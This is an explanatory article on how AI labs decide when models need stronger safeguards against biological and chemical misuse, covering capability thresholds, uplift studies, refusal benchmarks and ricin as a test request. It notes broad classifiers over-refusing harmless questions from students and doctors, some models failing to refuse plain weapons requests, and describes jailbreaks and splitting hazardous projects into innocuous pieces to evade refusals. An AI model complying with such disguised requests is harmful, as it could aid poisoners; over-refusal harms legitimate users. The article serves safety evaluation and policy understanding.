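# How AI labs decide when a model needs extra restrictions on dangerous-knowledge requests, such as how to make toxins

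## What labs restrict, and why some models get more restrictions than others

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), limit the help their models give on a few subjects where that help could contribute to mass deaths. Biological and chemical weapons, including toxins, are among these subjects.

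A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. A company can train the model to decline certain requests, or add a guardrail around the model, such as a separate program that checks requests and blocks some of them. Companies have long trained their models to refuse openly dangerous requests. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given some of their models more extensive protections against biological and chemical misuse. They decide whether a model needs these protections before releasing it, based largely on what it can do.

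A model can learn about poisons without anyone deliberately teaching it. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training material as publicly available internet text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Material this broad includes a good deal of biology and chemistry. Models can also develop abilities that the developer didn't aim for. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The company had not explicitly trained them for this, yet they outperformed specialised protein-modelling systems. Anthropic added that the same skill could help a malicious person design a dangerous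 virus.

Knowledge like this is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate work or cause harm. An emergency doctor and a poisoner may ask how a toxin acts on the body in much the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A rule against any help with isolating toxins would have ruled out help with captopril too. Live vaccines raise the same problem, because making them requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The topic of a request is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors take advantage of this by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research.

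### Public information, capability and willingness

People often conflate three questions when they argue about these restrictions: whether the information is public, whether a model can use it to give a particular person help that works, and whether the model will do so when asked.

A model can give more help than the bare facts already on the internet, so the common objection that it does no harm by repeating them is only partly right. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, acknowledges that protocols for developing biological weapons may already be online, but raises the concern that a model can provide information that is more detailed, more accessible or better fitted to the person asking. For example, a scientific paper is written for trained readers and can't help them further if their attempt fails, whereas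 a model can suggest what went wrong from a description of the failure.

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have, so it depends heavily on what those resources are. Anthropic asks outside experts to score its models' help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means "no useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search" and 4 means insights that few experts could provide. A model that recites a textbook passage about a toxin scores 0, even if the passage looks alarming.

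Uplift also depends on who is asking, since an explanation that saves a beginner months may be worthless to a virologist. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it was worried about "novice uplift", which means enabling people without a background in biology to do potentially dangerous things. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company was more concerned at the time about people replicating threats that experts already understood well than about unknown threats.

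A model's capability is hard to judge because the model can have the right knowledge and still fail to get a beginner through the work. Two experiments published in February 2026 illustrate this gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on short-answer and coding problems in biology, all done on a computer. Novices with only internet access got about 5% right, while those who also had language models got more than 17%. On one set of difficult virology questions, the group with models averaged 0.277 and the other group 0.051. Anthropic gives the expert average on that test as 0.221, so the novices with models did about as well as experts, at least on the test.

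*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab, working on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use ordinary websites, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often gave wrong answers when a task called for specific genetic sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

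Too few people finished in either group for the trial to detect a moderate effect, so it does not prove that models give no practical help. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a more than doubled chance of success. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial used models from summer 2025, and later releases are much more capable. Even so, it shows that a high score on written questions does not establish that a model can guide a novice through physical work.

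A company can change how willing a model is to answer without changing what it knows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. During development, the company also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards for testing, because refusals distort the results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it found that refusals lowered some scores, so it used several results from an earlier helpful-only version instead.

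Neither a refusal nor a fluent answer is evidence of whether a model can give help that works. A weak model that answers everything may well be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses almost every harmful request.

### Why a stronger model may need more than refusals

People can get around trained refusals. A jailbreak is an attempt to bypass a model's guardrails and obtain an answer that the company meant to withhold. If the model can offer no more than a textbook, a successful jailbreak gains the attacker very little, and an imperfect refusal may be good enough. A jailbreak matters more when the model is more capable. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many adversaries to work hard to get past the safeguards on its strongest models, because the uplift from those models would be valuable to them.

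OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) distinguishes high-level explanation, which the company wanted its models to keep giving, from detailed instructions and laboratory troubleshooting, which it judged risky to give someone who might misuse them. Troubleshooting matters because making a weapon is a long process that can fail at many points. So Anthropic tests whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step tasks, and puts less weight on what the model reveals in a single reply.

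Newer models can also do more of the work themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Training a model to refuse blunt, one-line requests is a weak defence against someone who splits a project into many pieces, most of which look like ordinary science.

For years, Anthropic blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced actors seeking help with highly risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, while its older models continued to answer many of them.

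A safety classifier does the blocking. It is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and stops those in a restricted category. Because it is separate from the main model, a user who gets the main model to cooperate must still get past the classifier. Heidecke told Axios that a failure rate of even one in 100,000 would not be good enough, and that OpenAI needed near-perfection, with human reviewers to catch what the automated systems missed.

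When Anthropic's classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model that may answer it. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said it chose Opus 5 because that model could not give a malicious user as much assistance. The restriction therefore depends on how much the model could help a malicious user, as well as on the topic.

A lab may also need heavier restrictions to release a model at all. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its biology and cybersecurity safeguards allowed it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. For Fable 5, Anthropic said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It went ahead with a broad classifier, which also caught harmless questions from students, doctors and researchers.

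### The decision from start to finish

OpenAI and Anthropic use different terms and different committees, but their procedures follow roughly the same order.

The company first defines a capability threshold, which is a written description of the ability that would call for stronger protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns whether a model can meaningfully help novices. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1, and a more demanding one for novel weapons, called CB-2. Setting the threshold in advance gives the company a standard for judging a new model when there is commercial pressure to release it.

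The company then tests the model. Some tests are automated sets of questions and tasks that it can run repeatedly during training. Others need people. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers, either to find out how much dangerous help a model can give or to try to break its safeguards. Red-teaming is hard to staff for biology because, as OpenAI has pointed out, most people who are good at breaking models cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at breaking models. OpenAI pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated exercises.

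The company then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Tests often don't settle this, and a company may add restrictions without finding that the model has crossed it. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a web browser and run code, as High capability in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed CB-1, but applied the matching protections anyway. It also restricted the model's help with dual-use research biology, even though it concluded that the model fell short of CB-2.

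That leaves a lot to judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's November models. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the new model did not reach CB-2, but criticised it for not making clear what score would have. He described such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought they mostly led to good decisions. His criticism has some merit, because someone still has to decide whether a set of test results meets a threshold defined in words.

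If the company decides that the model needs more protection, it adds restrictions and separately decides how strict to make them. For CB-1, Anthropic's measures include real-time classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights. A classifier that blocks anything related to toxins will stop more of the dangerous requests but also more homework questions, so the company has to choose how much harmless use it is willing to block.

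After release, the company monitors how people use the model. OpenAI's monitoring systems block responses that look unsafe and send some cases to human reviewers. After a review, OpenAI can suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic also keeps users' traffic for 30 days to spot new jailbreaks and to find harmless requests that its classifiers should have let through.

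## Why ricin and other poisons are used as test requests

Researchers often ask a model about poisons to check whether it refuses dangerous requests, and ricin appears in several published tests. Ricin is a protein found naturally in castor beans. According to Mayo Clinic's *Ricin poisoning*, it kills cells by stopping them from making the proteins they need.

The plant is common and useful. The State of Indiana's *Quick Facts About…Ricin* (2013) says gardeners grow it for its striking appearance. Manufacturers around the world process its beans for castor oil, and the processing removes the toxin from the oil, according to *Ricin*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The CDC, the US public health agency, says scientists have used ricin in experiments to kill cancer cells.

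### Ricin in law and in criminal cases

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, lists ricin in Schedule 1, which covers chemicals that can serve as weapons or weapon ingredients and have little or no other use. Countries may still make limited amounts for research, medicine and defence. Ricin and saxitoxin are the two toxins of biological origin on the list, according to a report from the organisation that oversees the treaty (OPCW, 2023). The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention also covers ricin (OPCW, *Ricin Fact Sheet*, 2014), so international law treats it as both a chemical and a biological weapon.

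In the United States, possessing ricin without registering can be a crime in itself. In 2018, a grand jury in Arkansas indicted a 21-year-old man on that single charge, according to *Little Rock Man Indicted After Producing Deadly Toxin Ricin*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Penalties can be much heavier when someone means to use the poison. A man accused of sending ricin letters to President Obama and other officials faced maximum sentences ranging from five years to life, depending on the charge, according to KUNC's *Mississippi Man Indicted In Ricin Letters Case* (2013). An Ohio man received six years for possessing ricin as a weapon and lying to the FBI about it, according to *Akron Man Sentenced to Six Years in Prison for Possessing Ricin*, also from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

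The best-known victim of ricin is Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident assassinated in London in 1978. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced only crude preparations.

New ricin cases keep appearing. *Arrest made in ricin exposure case in Hastings* (Delaney, 2026) reported that a suspected ricin release in Hastings, Michigan, in September 2026 forced many people out of their apartments and disrupted a hospital emergency room. Prosecutors charged a local man, who could face up to 20 years in prison. About two weeks later, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reported that a federal grand jury had indicted another man under the US law on biological weapons.

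### What makes ricin convenient for testing

No lab has publicly explained why it would test a model with ricin rather than another poison, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely reason is that almost anyone can see that a model should refuse to help make ricin, so graders can concentrate on what the model did.

Tests need some requests that every model should refuse. *RefusalBench*, which measures how models respond to questions about biological research, includes 15 such prompts. They are a check on the other results, because a low refusal rate on borderline research questions means something different if the model also answers openly dangerous ones. In May 2026, three of the 19 models tested failed to refuse even these prompts. A plain request for ricin can serve as the same kind of check.

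The clear legal position also makes these poisons useful as test requests, because few members of the public have a lawful reason to ask how to make a Schedule 1 chemical. By contrast, people disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss many unpleasant but legal subjects.

Ricin requests are also realistic, because offenders have looked for this information. A Virginia man used his government work computer to search for instructions before producing ricin, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Vienna man pleads guilty to illegally possessing ricin*. In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, disrupted a plot in which a doctor allegedly tried to make ricin for a branch of the Islamic State. Alexe reports that the doctor had used search engines and an AI chatbot for research. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*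 (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for instructions on biological weapons and poisons, including ricin.

### Harmless questions about the same poison

Many more people have innocent reasons to ask about ricin. Bowden reported in *Authorities* that the Arkansas man told an FBI agent he got the idea from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Millions of other people watched it, and some presumably wondered whether the poison was real. A good test has to check that a model can answer them while refusing someone who wants to make ricin.

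| Subject | Harmless topic | Harmful topic |
|---|---|---|
| Castor oil | Why the finished oil is safe to use | Making ricin |
| Medicine | Symptoms and emergency care | Poisoning someone without detection |
| Crime fiction | A detective who investigates a poisoning | Usable instructions for the poison in the story |
| History | The killing of Georgi Markov | Planning a similar killing |
| Toxicology | How ricin affects a cell | Making a toxin more dangerous |

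A model that reacts to the word "ricin" would refuse every request in the table, while one that reacts only to hostile language might answer the harmful requests if the user asked politely.

Some researchers have built this distinction into their work. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) examines models after developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from them. For the study, an AI model turned a text about poisoning methods into safe, general-knowledge questions, including what ricin is. If a model can no longer answer that question, the removal has gone too far. *SafeMol* (2026), a method for making chemistry models safer, deals with legitimate and harmful requests about the same hazardous molecules, so the chemistry alone doesn't determine whether a request is harmful. The trained model wrongly refused some requests about harmless molecules, but these refusals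 had little to do with how closely the molecules resembled dangerous ones.

Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart in professional research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a request to produce a toxin with one to design molecules that bind to a toxin from cobra venom, which resembles antivenom research. A model that relied on vocabulary would get both wrong, because only the legitimate request mentions a toxin.

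### How tests score the answers

The simplest test is to record whether the model complies with a harmful request. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely known set of such requests, includes one about a highly toxic compound in its category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The set comes with a language model trained to judge the answers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that this model's judgments match people's about as often as GPT-4's do.

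BioTIER, a newer test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers toxins, viruses, bacteria and other agents, and its labelling scheme includes ricin. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report in *BioTIER* that 15 specialists wrote the test's 542 prompts by hand. Models should refuse 398 of them when the request comes from a general user. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that wrongful refusals mostly involved these borderline prompts.

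The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times. If a company's filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models vote on whether the answer contains the specific information the user asked for. A harmful answer still counts as an answer if it is partial or starts with a warning, but general background alone counts as a refusal. Refusal rates for dangerous requests ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across 52 models.

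Developers have begun to publish their own results on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 64.6% on the requests that a model should refuse, the second highest of the 13 models it compares.

Some models reveal something useful before they refuse or a filter cuts them off, and a yes-or-no score can hide this. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry test, records these cases separately as "partial disclosure". Its safety section covers 282 molecules, including 50 poisons, 50 chemical warfare agents and 50 harmless substances.

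That test also combines the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests and the rate at which it answers harmless ones into a single score, using their geometric mean (the square root of their product). A model that refuses every request gets 100% on the dangerous molecules and 0% on the harmless ones, so its score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. A model that answers every request also scores zero, so a developer can't get a good score by making a model refuse everything or nothing.

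### Why a refusal says little about capability

All these scores measure whether a model provides the requested information. Marshall and colleagues state that theirs doesn't show whether that information is accurate, complete or usable. A model could fail the test by giving a confident answer that wouldn't work.

Refusal rates can also change quickly. The researchers tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. Google's filter produced none of Gemini's refusals in May but almost all of them in July. Changes to the safeguards are a much more plausible explanation for these swings than changes in the models' knowledge of biology.

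A less capable model may even refuse less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused 41.1% of the dangerous requests, compared with 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to ASL-3, the heavier protections Anthropic gives its most capable models. Judging danger by refusal rates would therefore wrongly rank Haiku as more dangerous than Sonnet.

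Some companies therefore report the two things separately. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) distinguishes a model's "abuse potential" from its "dual-use capabilities", and notes that terrorists seeking help with chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses malicious use and dual-use capabilities separately.

If a model answers a ricin request, its guardrails have failed, but that isn't good evidence of uplift. Offenders were finding ricin instructions online years before chatbots could help them, so a model that repeats such material may provide nothing beyond what a web search would.

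Ricin's fame is another weakness, because a model can learn to refuse the name without learning to recognise dangerous work in general. Such a model could pass a ricin test but do badly when a danger has no famous name. BioTIER tries to account for this by leaving the agent out of some prompts. Results from BioSecBench-Refusal suggest that the problem is common. Wintermute and colleagues gave 16 combinations of model and software 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Those that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the safeguards were responding to surface wording. The gap between the two refusal rates would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the routine tasks came from published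 research and often contained alarming terms, while the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning words.

### Poisons compared with pandemic pathogens

Ricin cannot spread from person to person through casual contact, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers About Ricin*. An attacker can therefore poison only the people the toxin reaches. A pandemic virus, by contrast, goes on to infect people far from the original attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that the ability to create a new, highly lethal and easily transmitted agent could lead to millions of deaths.

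A pandemic virus would also take more skill to make than a toxin. Building a working virus requires specialist knowledge, equipment and repeated laboratory practice. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios compares the work to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Alexe places toxins in an "uncomfortable middle ground" between improvised chemicals and complex biological weapons, because an attacker would still struggle to purify and spread them. Investigators concluded that the doctor in the Gujarat case, despite his medical training, had not managed to isolate ricin by the time police stopped him.

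Attempts to use ricin are much more common, however. Two ricin cases reached US courts within a few weeks in autumn 2026, whereas police have very rarely, if ever, caught someone trying to start a pandemic. A company should probably expect many more requests about poisons than serious requests about pandemic viruses, even though the viruses could do far more damage.

Whether a model refuses a ricin request has little bearing on whether OpenAI classes the model as High capability. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company leaves smaller harms to its other safety measures. It also gives biological tests priority over chemical ones, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the biological results to judge the whole category.

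Anthropic also has more than one layer of rules. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes the ASL-3 filters as targeting a narrow category of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company runs other classifiers to enforce its general usage rules. A request for help poisoning a relative would break those general rules however capable the model is, so a company has reason to block it even on a weak model.

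Ricin sometimes belongs with the more severe harms. Two treaties treat it as a weapon, and the Gujarat group allegedly planned mass poisonings in several cities. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping novices create "known biological or chemical threats", which could include toxins. A plan to poison thousands of people would be among the severe harms the framework addresses, even if the plotters asked the model about the same poison as someone planning to poison one person.

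## How labs define the capability that triggers restrictions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a document describing the abilities that require stronger protections. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April.

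Each company describes who a model might help, what those people could then make, and how much harm could follow. It also states what it will do if a model reaches that level of capability. Google DeepMind's thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could make | Scale of harm | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
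| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Add strong safeguards before release and protect the model against theft |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work | A highly dangerous new threat, or any regulated or new biological one if the model works alone | Possibly millions of deaths | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
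| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | New chemical or biological weapons | As bad as COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats |
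| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks | Significant but not severe | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks | Severe, with no figure given | The same, with a written safety case and tighter security |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are very similar. Both concern existing weapons and people with some technical background. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model that could guide a biology graduate could therefore cross both thresholds, even if it couldn't guide someone with no technical training.

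### What OpenAI counts as a severe risk

OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, as the table defines it. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

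The "net new" criterion can cover known viruses and poisons, even though people have made them before, because OpenAI also considers who could cause the harm, at what scale and at what cost. For example, it would be new for a recent graduate to produce a known virus that state laboratories can already make.

These criteria also led OpenAI to drop some risks from its list. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped testing persuasion under the framework, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category.

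The same revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the two remaining levels as High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could create unprecedented ones.

OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it committed to stop developing any such model until it had. In April 2025 it had no models at that level. It has since announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, publishing that conclusion the day after reaching it. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

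### How Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of required protections. The lower CBRN threshold concerned help to people with basic technical backgrounds and required ASL-3 protections. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which required protections beyond ASL-3.

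Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. CB-1 kept the earlier focus on people with basic technical backgrounds but left out radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 concerns adversaries smaller than a state, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. A model reaches CB-2 if it could give such a team the help it would otherwise need from a world-leading specialist, at every stage from designing a new weapon to using it. Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds of these specialists. It compares what people could do with the model to what they could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

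The CB-2 wording dates from May 2026. The earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, though the policy's own change log lists it as a revision. A model needs more expertise to meet the new threshold, since it could speed up a team of experts considerably without being able to replace one of the world's best specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threat it was concerned about, which is plausible, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic launched Fable 5 shortly afterward, in June.

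The February rewrite also gave thresholds a smaller role. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

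Anthropic now relies more on a written argument about risk than on a list of controls for each level. It publishes this argument every three to six months in a Risk Report that covers all its released models. In each report, it must explain how much risk remains after its protections, whether any model has crossed a threshold, and why the benefits justify the risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

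Asking a company for an argument suits the evidence better than asking for a yes-or-no answer, because the company can explain what it doesn't know. But it makes the policy harder to enforce, since outsiders can more easily check whether a company applied a particular control than whether its argument was strong enough.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The one for weapons covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm normally means a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a model could reach the level by making an attack more likely or more destructive. The framework doesn't describe the reference scenarios.

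A model can improve between full assessments, so Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level and uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model has come. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how near it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves adding protections. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change the threshold after a model has reached it.

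Before general release, a model at the critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for significant but less severe harm. This level requires a risk assessment but no safety case. The tracked level probably fits an attack with a poison such as ricin better than any other threshold in the table.

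*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considered the April update an improvement but found the new governance section thin. It also criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Other companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Every policy METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds. The companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's.

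### Why "meaningful" help has no number

OpenAI's High threshold depends on the word "meaningful", and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objected that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or 100% of them.

A company could pick a figure, but it would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance is ten times as high, but it has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Another model might raise a skilled person's chance from 40% to 60%, which is only one and a half times as high but an increase of 20 points. Which model is more dangerous depends on how many people of each kind would try and what they would make. In simplified form:

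extra expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm from each success

Tests of a model mostly give evidence about the part in brackets. They can't show how many people would attempt an attack. A small increase in each person's chance of success could matter a great deal if thousands tried, but hardly at all if nobody did.

Labs also need a baseline for the chance "without the model". OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If a company compared each model only with the one before, a series of modest improvements could eventually let a novice build a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. However, experiments can't fully recreate the conditions of 2021, because volunteers in a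 control group use today's internet.

Even if a company defined "meaningful" with a figure and a baseline, a trial might not be precise enough to show whether a model met the definition. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, had too wide a range of plausible effects to show whether the models produced a 50% improvement, or even a doubling.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support confident predictions about such a margin. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the margin.

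OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, clarifies the company's earlier wording with examples. It divides CBRN capability into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers minimal advantage over a search engine or gives minor help to experts. Tier 2 uses the same definition as the High threshold and adds that the model gives accurate, detailed help, similar to talking to a subject expert, that a non-specialist would find difficult to get from the open internet or manuals. This is clearer than "meaningful" alone, but someone still has to judge whether a model's help is similar enough to an expert's.

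A vague threshold lets a company decide in its own favour, especially when a launch is near. OpenAI partly guards against this by sometimes adding protection when in doubt, as it did with ChatGPT agent. The critique of OpenAI's framework also considered biological misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened, and the company could then withdraw the model. That is less reassuring for a pandemic virus, because a single successful attempt could be enough to start a pandemic.

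### Did Anthropic weaken its commitments?

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and critics accuse it of relaxing its promises as they became inconvenient. The company originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, it dropped the commitment to prepare the next level's tests in advance, which it wrote "would add unnecessary complexity". In May, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop.

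Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a defined process for changes, including board approval. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded one through a jailbreak than through theft.

The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Until then Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its protections kept the risk at an acceptable level. Without those protections, it would have had to stop, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

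Anthropic still promises to delay development or release if it has a clear lead over its competitors, until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It also promises to delay if all its leading competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 without meeting that definition would trigger neither.

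In its defence, Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It also doubted that any company could meet the hardest requirements alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

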